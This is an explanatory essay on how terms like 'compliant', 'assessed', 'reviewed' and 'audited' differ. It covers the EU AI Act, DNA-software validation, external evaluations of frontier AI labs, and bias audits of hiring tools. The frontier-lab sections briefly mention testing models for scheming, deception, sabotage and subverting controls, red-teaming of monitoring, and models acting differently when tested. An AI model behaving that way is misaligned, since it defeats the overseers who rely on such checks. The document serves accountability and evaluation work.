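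The dates in the table are later than those in the original Act, which set August 2026 for most listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Because of the postponement, a vendor that calls its hiring software "EU AI Act compliant" at the end of 2026 may have met the high-risk requirements a year early, or may mean only that it obeys the parts of the Act already in force, such as the bans on certain practices. General-purpose models, like those behind chatbots, have had separate obligations since August 2025, and the Act requires no CE marking for the models themselves.

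Providers can more easily show that a system meets the legal requirements if they follow a harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the request of the European Commission. The Commission then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that conforms to such a standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. According to CEPA, the European standards bodies published the first such standard for the AI Act in July 2026. It covers how providers of high-risk systems organise and document their quality controls, and the presumption will apply only once the Commission formally recognises it.

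An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no such presumption of conformity, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the Act. The two also differ in substance. CEPA describes the standard as dealing with the general management of AI, and the Act as placing specific legal obligations on providers of high-risk applications. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the software firm sets its own objectives and can exclude a control if it gives good reasons, but the Act does not let it exclude human oversight of the ranking tool in this way. Most of the Act's requirements also apply to each high-risk system, while the certificate covers how the organisation manages its systems.

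Even the new European standard will create a presumption of conformity only for quality controls. Sufficient accuracy is a separate requirement, which needs a separate standard or other evidence.

The ISO/IEC work is still useful because a firm that already assigns responsibility, records risks and monitors its products will have much of the material that the Act requires. CEPA expects companies to adopt both standards but warns that small vendors may struggle with the cost. A small vendor that sells high-risk systems in Europe and can afford only one has good reason to put the legal requirements first, although its customers may keep asking for the certificate they have heard of.

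### Meeting a standard and missing its purpose

Declarations, certificates and presumptions of conformity all depend on the standard requiring the right things. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which the standard required too little. US crime laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret DNA samples, which often contain several people's DNA. The software produces a likelihood ratio, a number for how strongly the DNA evidence supports the idea that a particular person contributed to the sample. Laboratories test the software before they use it in criminal cases, and the standard, ASB 018, published in 2020, sets requirements for those tests.

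The researchers collected the five test reports they could find in a public repository, all on a program called STRmix. They extracted every requirement in ASB 018 that contained the word "shall" and looked for a passage in each report that could satisfy it. Where a requirement was ambiguous, they chose the most permissive reading. They then compared the reports with the goals they inferred from the standard and its factsheet. All five reports could be read as compliant but fell short of the goals.

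One goal was to test the whole process, including the analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to a sample. In the New York City laboratory's 2021 report, analysts underestimated this number for 25 of 40 five-person samples. Two other laboratories avoided this source of error by giving the software the true number, which nobody knows in a real case. ASB 018 allowed this because it has separate requirements for accuracy and user input, and a laboratory can satisfy both without measuring how user input affects accuracy.

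Another goal was to judge the software against performance levels set in advance. But the standard only requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and similar qualities. Maryland's state police found false negative rates of up to 16%, so the software could miss a true contributor about one time in six. They concluded that it had performed as expected, although the report had not defined an acceptable rate.

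The most serious gap was that none of the five reports used failures to rule out any kind of DNA sample. Under ASB 018, a laboratory is meant to learn from failures which kinds the software cannot handle reliably. Some reports described failures as "not unexpected" or relied on trained analysts to notice them, although no experiment had tested whether analysts would.

Jin and colleagues set out to find the worst that the standard permits, and a stricter assessor might have failed some of the reports. Three of the five reports predate ASB 018, and only one, Maryland's, claims to comply with it. STRmix's developers say 91 US laboratories use the program, so the five reports may not be typical. The study also gives no estimate of how often the software has produced a wrong result in a real case. Its finding is that a laboratory could meet ASB 018, on a reading the text allows, without doing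 what the standard was meant to ensure.

The older reports also support that finding. If tests from before 2020 can already pass, laboratories may not need to change much to comply. Likewise, a vendor's announcement that it conforms to a new AI standard would read the same whether the vendor had improved its practices or only found a standard that already fit them.

In *U.S. v. Anderson*, a federal court found that a genotyping program complied with the relevant standards, including ASB 018, and counted this in favour of admitting the evidence. In two other federal cases, *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had validated. They could do so because the laboratories' studies had set limits, which ASB 018 does not explicitly require.

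## "Assessed", "evaluated" and "reviewed"

A certifier has a written standard to apply, even if it is weak. Outsiders who examine frontier models, the most capable AI models, rarely have a standard for how much they must examine, so they negotiate the work with the company that built the model. The company then describes the work in a new model's system card or in a risk report, where it explains every few months why it thinks the dangers of its models are acceptable. It usually writes that outsiders "assessed", "evaluated" or "reviewed" something, and readers can't tell from any of these verbs how much the outsiders did.

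The work these words describe may be a few days of prompting a model through an interface like the one customers use, or months inside the company with access to staff and internal data. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, has done several kinds. Its dated list of publications, *Updates*, includes "predeployment" evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and "red-teaming" exercises in which one or two people spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in a company's internal monitoring.

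In ordinary English, "evaluated" suggests somebody ran tests and "reviewed" suggests somebody read a document, while "assessed" could mean either. AI companies do not keep to these meanings. OpenAI describes outside tests of GPT-5 as "external capability assessments" and, in the next sentence, as "independent evaluations". Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people who build them, also uses "assessed" for testing. In *Scheming research*, it says it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own goal) and sabotage.

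### What gives an assessment weight

Access limits what an assessor can find. Someone who sees only a model's answers can show that it sometimes fails but, as Seth and Sankarapu argue, cannot establish that it has no hidden objectives. With more access, an assessor can read the model's chain of thought (the working it writes out before answering) or look at what the company rewarded in training. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and private information about how they used and monitored AI in-house. Tests of released models would have missed any models the companies used only internally.

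Time matters more for some claims than for others. Three weeks may be enough to show that a monitoring system has holes, because finding one proves it, but supporting a claim that the system has no serious holes takes much longer.

An evaluation's scope can matter as much as its quality. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run, so it could do excellent work and still learn little about OpenAI's other runs.

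Funding is another complication. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

A company that can block reports can mislead readers even if every assessor is careful. It may publish only the favourable reports, and readers cannot know how many others there were. Redaction, the removal of passages before publication, is milder, particularly if the assessor has seen the removed passages. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and the unredacted drafts with METR.

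An assessor may also check a company's reasoning without checking its facts. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in which the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about internal use of the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

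Anthropic could therefore have truthfully written that METR reviewed its report and agreed with the conclusion. Most readers would have taken this to mean that METR found Anthropic's evidence convincing. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

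*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes AI Assurance Levels to grade differences like these. Without such a grade, readers have to look up the terms of each engagement.

### Three arrangements from 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework, provides for outside review of its risk reports. Reviewers receive a private version of the report, redacted only as Anthropic needs to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days on whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, and whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. They may not disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct. Reviewers mainly check the reasoning, since they start from the company's own account, although Anthropic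 expects to spend some time answering their questions.

The policy requires this full process only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Other reviews can have weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely from the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 report, and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

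On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto what they publish. Boero (2026) put the lack of a veto in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish, so "independently evaluated" could describe quite different work within the same company.

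OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, writes primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consultancy than to public assurance.

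Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an agreement that gives Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether they get any further access they request, and sees the report before release. Transluce takes no payment and controls the text, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce also warns that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised access at that level, and that many safety researchers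 thought the programme fell far short.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

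By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing about scope. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called Meinke's remark a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, OpenAI could still truthfully say that Apollo had assessed its models. Faisal's headline calls the pilot an audit, which goes further than OpenAI did.

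| Term | External review under Anthropic's policy | METR inside Anthropic | Embedded assessments at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Private version of the risk report, plus some answers to questions | Internal tools, data and staff | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the assessor |
| Time | Comments requested within 30 days | Eleven weeks for the November report | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
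| Redaction | Reviewers may not disclose confidential information | Anthropic can redact; METR can disclose that it did, and whether findings depended on the missing material | OpenAI can ask for redactions; Transluce and Apollo can explain how these affected their conclusions |
| Delay | The policy gives Anthropic no right to one | METR published a week after its work at Anthropic ended | OpenAI can request one |
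| Veto | None in the policy, but Anthropic had one over METR's October review | None | None over whole reports, but Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

### METR's November report on Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much Anthropic's own AI is speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic, who held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

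METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, attributes this judgement to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. METR estimated that since October 2025 these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that this figure might differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks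 than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's rate of progress has exactly doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution. The extra 0.2 would come from other causes, such as more staff or computing power.

Such shares are hard to prove in public, whoever they credit. Anthropic attributed the gains in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to human researchers after interviewing the people involved. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic describing these interviews as its most direct evidence and also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

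Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", but they removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

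According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. Readers cannot check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz infers that the redacted evidence supports acceleration more strongly than the published numbers do. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

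A reader can conclude from the published numbers alone that Anthropic's progress has probably sped up, by anything from a little to nearly threefold. To accept "about twice", the reader has to trust METR's judgement of evidence that the public cannot examine. That judgement deserves some weight because METR had long access, refused payment and was open about the redactions, but outsiders still cannot repeat the analysis.

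The Associated Press story *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) describes Anthropic as developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". This omits the restriction to well-specified tasks, and a reader could easily take it to mean that Anthropic now releases models twice as often.

### How METR's reading differed from the August risk report

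METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day. Its title matches that of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues two weeks earlier, except for the name of the section. But METR had far more information this time, because Anthropic had shared extensive internal data as well as the private version of the August report. A buyer who saw only that METR had "reviewed" both sections would have no reason to trust one review more than the other.

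According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the public version of the August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

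Both phrases fit a figure of 1.97, and Anthropic had some reason for its choice, because it suspected that its central estimate was too high. But Anthropic's policy counts acceleration as dramatic at two. Readers of the public version would have concluded that Anthropic was still below the threshold, while readers of the private version would have known that it might not be. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that METR later gave for the benchmark index.

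METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Crossing such a threshold does not necessarily mean there is immediate danger, so the two organisations disagreed mainly about how Anthropic should have described its position.

Published estimates of the speedup also varied with the models Anthropic counted. Mowshowitz reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more, and that a system card for one of the company's Haiku models put it at about 1.7. Adding recent internal models, which outsiders could not have tested, raised the figure to 1.9.

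### Three ways to describe a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. The doubling is measured against both the rate the company would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI.

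"Doubling" means fitting two years of earlier progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a company that used to triple both its computing power and its efficiency each year made a ninefold annual gain. At double the rate, it would gain 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily have this effect.

The same evidence can support different statements about such a threshold. Suppose METR's index is the right measure, and the company has only the estimate of 1.9 and the interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The company could write that it "has not crossed" the threshold, because 1.9 is less than two. It could also write that it "cannot rule out" a crossing, because the interval extends well above two. Or it could leave the question open and announce that it is treating the threshold as crossed. Each statement would place the burden of proof differently.

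The claim that a model "has not crossed" a threshold reads like a finding that the ability is absent. To support it fully, a company would need to show that its tests would have revealed the ability if the model had it. But if stronger safeguards apply only once someone demonstrates a crossing, whoever suspects one has to prove it, and weak tests benefit the company. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold for biology, which concerns AI that could replace the few specialists able to develop novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

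A company that writes "cannot rule out" accepts the burden of showing that its model is below the threshold and admits that it has not done so. Missing evidence therefore counts against the company. However, readers cannot tell from the phrase how likely the model is to have crossed the threshold, since the wording would be accurate at a probability of 3% or 60%. The phrase also does not commit the company to any action.

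"Treated as if crossed" commits the company to applying the stronger safeguards without waiting for proof that they are needed, and anyone who wants to remove them has to show that they are not. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, but it could no longer clearly rule this out. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated that model as reaching the lower of its two current thresholds for such weapons, which covers significant help for people with basic technical training. This does not prove that the model can give such help. The wording also requires little more from a company that already has the safeguards in place, and may leave it with less reason to find out what the model can do.

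Anthropic has some freedom to choose among these wordings because its policy does not fix the tests in advance. The company says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The Maryland laboratory had similar freedom when it judged its DNA software without first defining an acceptable error rate.

For automated AI research, the policy also allows a conclusion based on a forecast, because the doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or expects it. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It did so in an amended S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. It based the conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

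A forecast lets a company act before the change arrives, which is useful if safeguards take months to build. But outsiders can only ask whether a forecast was reasonable, whereas they can check past benchmark scores. An investor who read only that Anthropic had met the threshold would probably assume that the doubling had already happened. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it has. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra as concluding, after reading METR's report alongside Anthropic's policy, that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold "has already been crossed". Anthropic can reply that METR's index estimate is still slightly below two, though METR's overall judgement was "around twice".

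Whether Anthropic has observed a model crossing the threshold or only expects one to could affect how much outside checking its policy requires. The policy mandates full external review of a significantly redacted report if Anthropic concludes that the model it covers has crossed the threshold. Since Anthropic based its statement on future models, it could argue that no current model has crossed and that a report on its current models does not need full review. METR already has deeper access than that review would involve, but under a separate arrangement.

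## "Audited" and the levels of assurance

METR and Apollo Research had to negotiate the terms of their work with the companies they examined. Financial auditors have much less to negotiate, because professional standards, and often the law, already determine what their work must include. "Audited" therefore means more than "assessed" when a company uses it about its accounts, but it may not when a company uses it about an AI system.

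### What an audit of accounts involves

Suppose a manufacturer reports that it holds stock worth $40 million. The auditor must be independent of the manufacturer and so cannot, for example, own its shares. The criteria are a published set of accounting rules, including rules on how to value stock. To gather evidence, the auditor might attend the annual stock count, recount some of the items, and compare the recorded costs with suppliers' invoices. The auditor then gives a formal opinion on whether the accounts are right in all material respects. An error is material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of people who use the accounts, as an empty warehouse probably would and a few miscounted boxes would not.

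An auditor's opinion can be unfavourable. In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts except for a particular matter. In an adverse opinion, the auditor concludes that the accounts as a whole do not give a fair picture. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence may issue a disclaimer, declining to give an opinion. Readers who see the phrase "audited accounts" therefore learn only that an audit took place, and have to open the report to learn the result.

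A manufacturer also gains little by keeping the auditor out of its largest warehouse, because the auditor will then have to qualify the opinion or disclaim one. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is weaker in this respect. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but no professional standard specifies what Apollo should conclude from that. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that AI auditors follow the accountants' approach and draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

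### Reasonable and limited assurance

An audit of accounts gives reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence. Under the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which many countries use or adapt, the auditor states the conclusion positively, writing that "in our opinion, the financial statements present fairly, in all material respects", the company's financial position.

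Limited assurance is a lower level, and the practitioner expresses it negatively: "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the information is materially wrong. Companies often buy limited assurance for half-year accounts and for sustainability figures such as carbon emissions.

The two sentences differ because the practitioner does less work for limited assurance. To give limited assurance on the manufacturer's stock, the practitioner might compare this year's total with last year's and ask a manager to explain any jump, without visiting a warehouse unless the answers seem wrong. How much reassurance "Nothing has come to our attention" gives therefore depends on how thorough the search was. ISAE 3000, the board's general standard for assurance on matters other than past accounts, requires a limited assurance report to state that the assurance is substantially lower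 than in a reasonable assurance engagement. Researchers have tested in experiments whether readers notice the difference.

Auditors often use a simple formula to plan how much work to do:

audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk

The risk of material misstatement is the chance that the accounts contain a material error before the auditor starts. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's work would miss such an error. Multiplying the two gives the audit risk, which is the chance that a material error exists and the auditor misses it. If an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance of a material error and wants an audit risk of no more than 5%, the tests can miss such errors at most 10% of the time (0.05 ÷ 0.5). If lighter procedures missed 40% of them, the audit risk would be 20%. These percentages are illustrative, since the standards leave the levels to professional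 judgement.

The inputs to this formula would be hard to estimate for a claim about an AI model. Nobody has a long record of how often AI companies' safety claims turn out to be wrong, and a tester can't easily estimate how often a test would miss a dangerous behaviour, particularly if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Reasonable assurance is a more realistic aim for claims about a company's procedures, such as whether staff completed a required review before a release.

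Accountants also do work that gives no assurance. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the practitioner agree on a list of steps, and the practitioner reports the facts found without giving an opinion. The report might record that the practitioner counted 400 boxes where the company's records showed 410. Readers have to decide for themselves whether the difference matters. Many exercises that people call AI audits are closer to this than to an audit of accounts.

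### How AI researchers use the word

In 2022, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini published *Who Audits the Auditors?*, the first broad survey of the field. They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or was directly relevant to algorithmic audits, surveyed 152 people from this group and interviewed ten industry leaders. They found that AI audits were popular but poorly defined. They argued that without common standards, outsiders would find it difficult to verify a claim that a product had been audited, whoever the auditor was. They recommended mandatory independent audits against clearly defined standards, publication of the main findings, and possibly accreditation for auditors. The study predates ChatGPT, so it is better evidence of how the field began than of how it works now.

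More recent research suggests that the definition has not become much firmer. In August 2026, *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* reviewed writing on system integration audits, which examine how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. The auditor might check whether a hospital's diagnostic model receives patient records in the right format, or how doctors use its recommendations. The researchers started with 4,259 documents, and 58 met their criteria.

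Only 44.8% of the 58 documents use the term "auditor", and most of those do not describe the auditor's position, qualifications or skills. Nearly two-thirds (65.5%) propose or outline an audit method rather than apply an existing one. Almost three-quarters rely on an internal approach, often because outsiders could not get the necessary data or model access. Fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. The documents describe more than 28 approaches and 33 qualities to assess, so two audits could have almost nothing in common.

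The reviewers compared this work with aerospace, where integration audits have existed since the 1960s and require independent auditors, a recognised standard and tests of the whole system. They concluded that the AI versions "more closely resemble evaluations than formal audits". One study in the collection set out to audit AI systems that classify skin lesions for melanoma, but measured only the performance of the models inside them. This is similar to the mistake a financial auditor would make by checking one subsidiary and giving an opinion on the whole group.

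These figures cover published writing on a fairly narrow subject, so they don't measure what share of AI companies' audits lack an independent auditor. The reviewers searched mainly academic databases and may have missed work in industry. They also ran the searches in November 2024, before METR and others made their 2026 arrangements with laboratories. The high share of proposals is expected in a young field, but vendors who write "audited" are relying on the reputation of an older one.

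### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a scale for AI audits like the one accountants use. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The level is separate from the result, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Typical work | What the auditor still takes on trust | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
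|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months testing one system through an interface, with some internal information | Most of what the company states about itself | Achievable, with early pilots already done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work on one or more systems and on company practices, with staff interviews and internal records | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026 |
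| AAL-3, high | Several years of oversight, with full access to models and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, including checks of the computer hardware | That nobody has an entirely new way to evade the checks or knows a hidden flaw in the cryptography | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

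The proposal illustrates the difference between levels with example conclusions. After three weeks at AAL-1, an auditor might write, "We found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This has the negative form of a limited assurance conclusion, and a model whose abilities appear only under skilled prompting could pass. At AAL-2, the auditor might report having reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. The auditor has checked specific facts and could catch a company that had published only its favourable results. At AAL-3, the auditor could report that no undisclosed training run above an agreed size had taken place, because the auditor can see how the company uses its computing power.

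The higher levels are better at detecting deliberate fraud. Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find mistakes and carelessness, but a company that set out to hide a model from them would probably succeed. Auditors at AAL-3 would catch most concealment. AAL-4 is for situations in which the parties do not trust each other at all, such as an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They suggest the latter might be companies that, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best available. They avoid being more prescriptive, partly because of cost. They estimate, with what they call great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two highest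 levels several million dollars a year.

The scale would make claims such as "independently audited" much easier to interpret, since a buyer who saw "AAL-1" could look up what the auditor had taken on trust. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic had several features of AAL-2, including interviews and access to extensive internal data. But METR was answering one question about the speed of research, whereas an AAL-2 audit would cover the company's safety practices more broadly.

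An accountant might take the names of AAL-1 and AAL-2 to mean the same thing, however, because accountants once used "moderate" for the assurance from a review of accounts, which they now call "limited". Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. They include it because it is better than self-assessment and gives the field a starting point. That is a reasonable way to build a profession, but it lets a company describe three weeks of testing as an audit, and the public may never learn the level.

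A high assurance level also does not make up for a weak criterion, and under the proposal auditors would judge a company partly by its own safety policies. In ordinary accounting, the company under audit normally pays the auditor. The proposal is stricter on this point, because at AAL-3 someone else would have to pay.

### HireVue's audit

HireVue sells software that employers use to assess job applicants through recorded video interviews. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about HireVue's analysis of applicants' faces. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it was dropping facial analysis. In the same press release, it publicised an audit by ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, and quoted ORCAA's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

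Alex Engler, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the report and wrote in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021) that the audit was much narrower. ORCAA had examined one use of the software, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. It had not examined the facial analysis or the assessments that predict employee performance, which were the critics' main targets. Engler did not think the report supported the conclusion that all of HireVue's assessments were unbiased.

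HireVue invited that broader conclusion by announcing the audit alongside the end of facial analysis, which made it easy to suppose that the auditor had dealt with the controversy. The phrase "work as advertised" also leaves the criterion unclear. Taken literally, it means that the product does what HireVue's own advertising claims, and a product can match modest advertising without being fair.

None of this shows that ORCAA did poor work. An audit of one product can be careful and useful, and ORCAA did not control its client's press releases. Financial auditors have somewhat more protection, because international standards require them to read the rest of a company's annual report and speak up if it materially contradicts the accounts they audited. This duty does not extend to every press release.

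Critics call this kind of problem audit washing. In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, Goodman and Trehu (2022) use the term, by analogy with greenwashing, for inadequate audits that give false assurance that a company is following laws or norms. The HireVue case suggests a wider definition, because a sound audit can also give false assurance if the company describes it too broadly.

### New York City's bias audits

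Governments can reduce this freedom by defining the audit in law, as New York City did with Local Law 144. Since July 2023, an employer in the city may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or vendor.

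The audit's main calculation is the impact ratio. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, then divides that share by the highest share for any group. If the tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8 (40 ÷ 50). For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The calculation covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, but not age or disability.

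US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer with a ratio of 0.4 can satisfy the audit requirement by publishing the figure, though the tool may well break other laws against discrimination. The audit resembles what accountants call agreed-upon procedures, since the auditor follows set steps and reports numbers without having to give an opinion on whether the tool is fair. The claim "Our hiring tool has passed an independent bias audit" would be misleading, because the law sets no passing score.

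The result can also conceal a problem at a particular employer. The city's rules let several employers share one audit of a vendor's tool if each has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose one employer's version selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5. The vendor's other customers together select 360 of 900 men and 360 of 900 women, a ratio of 1. The pooled figures are 400 of 1,000 men and 380 of 1,000 women, so the first employer could publish a ratio of 0.95.

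For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law required, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (just under 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (just over 3%).

These low numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tool does. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such tool, might have concluded that its tool falls outside the law, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell which explanation is right.

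Employers' discretion may also have affected which results the public saw. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have performed well, but an employer that received a bad result could also have stopped using the tool or decided that the law did not cover it. In that case, the published audits would give job applicants too favourable an impression of hiring tools in general, even if every figure was correct.

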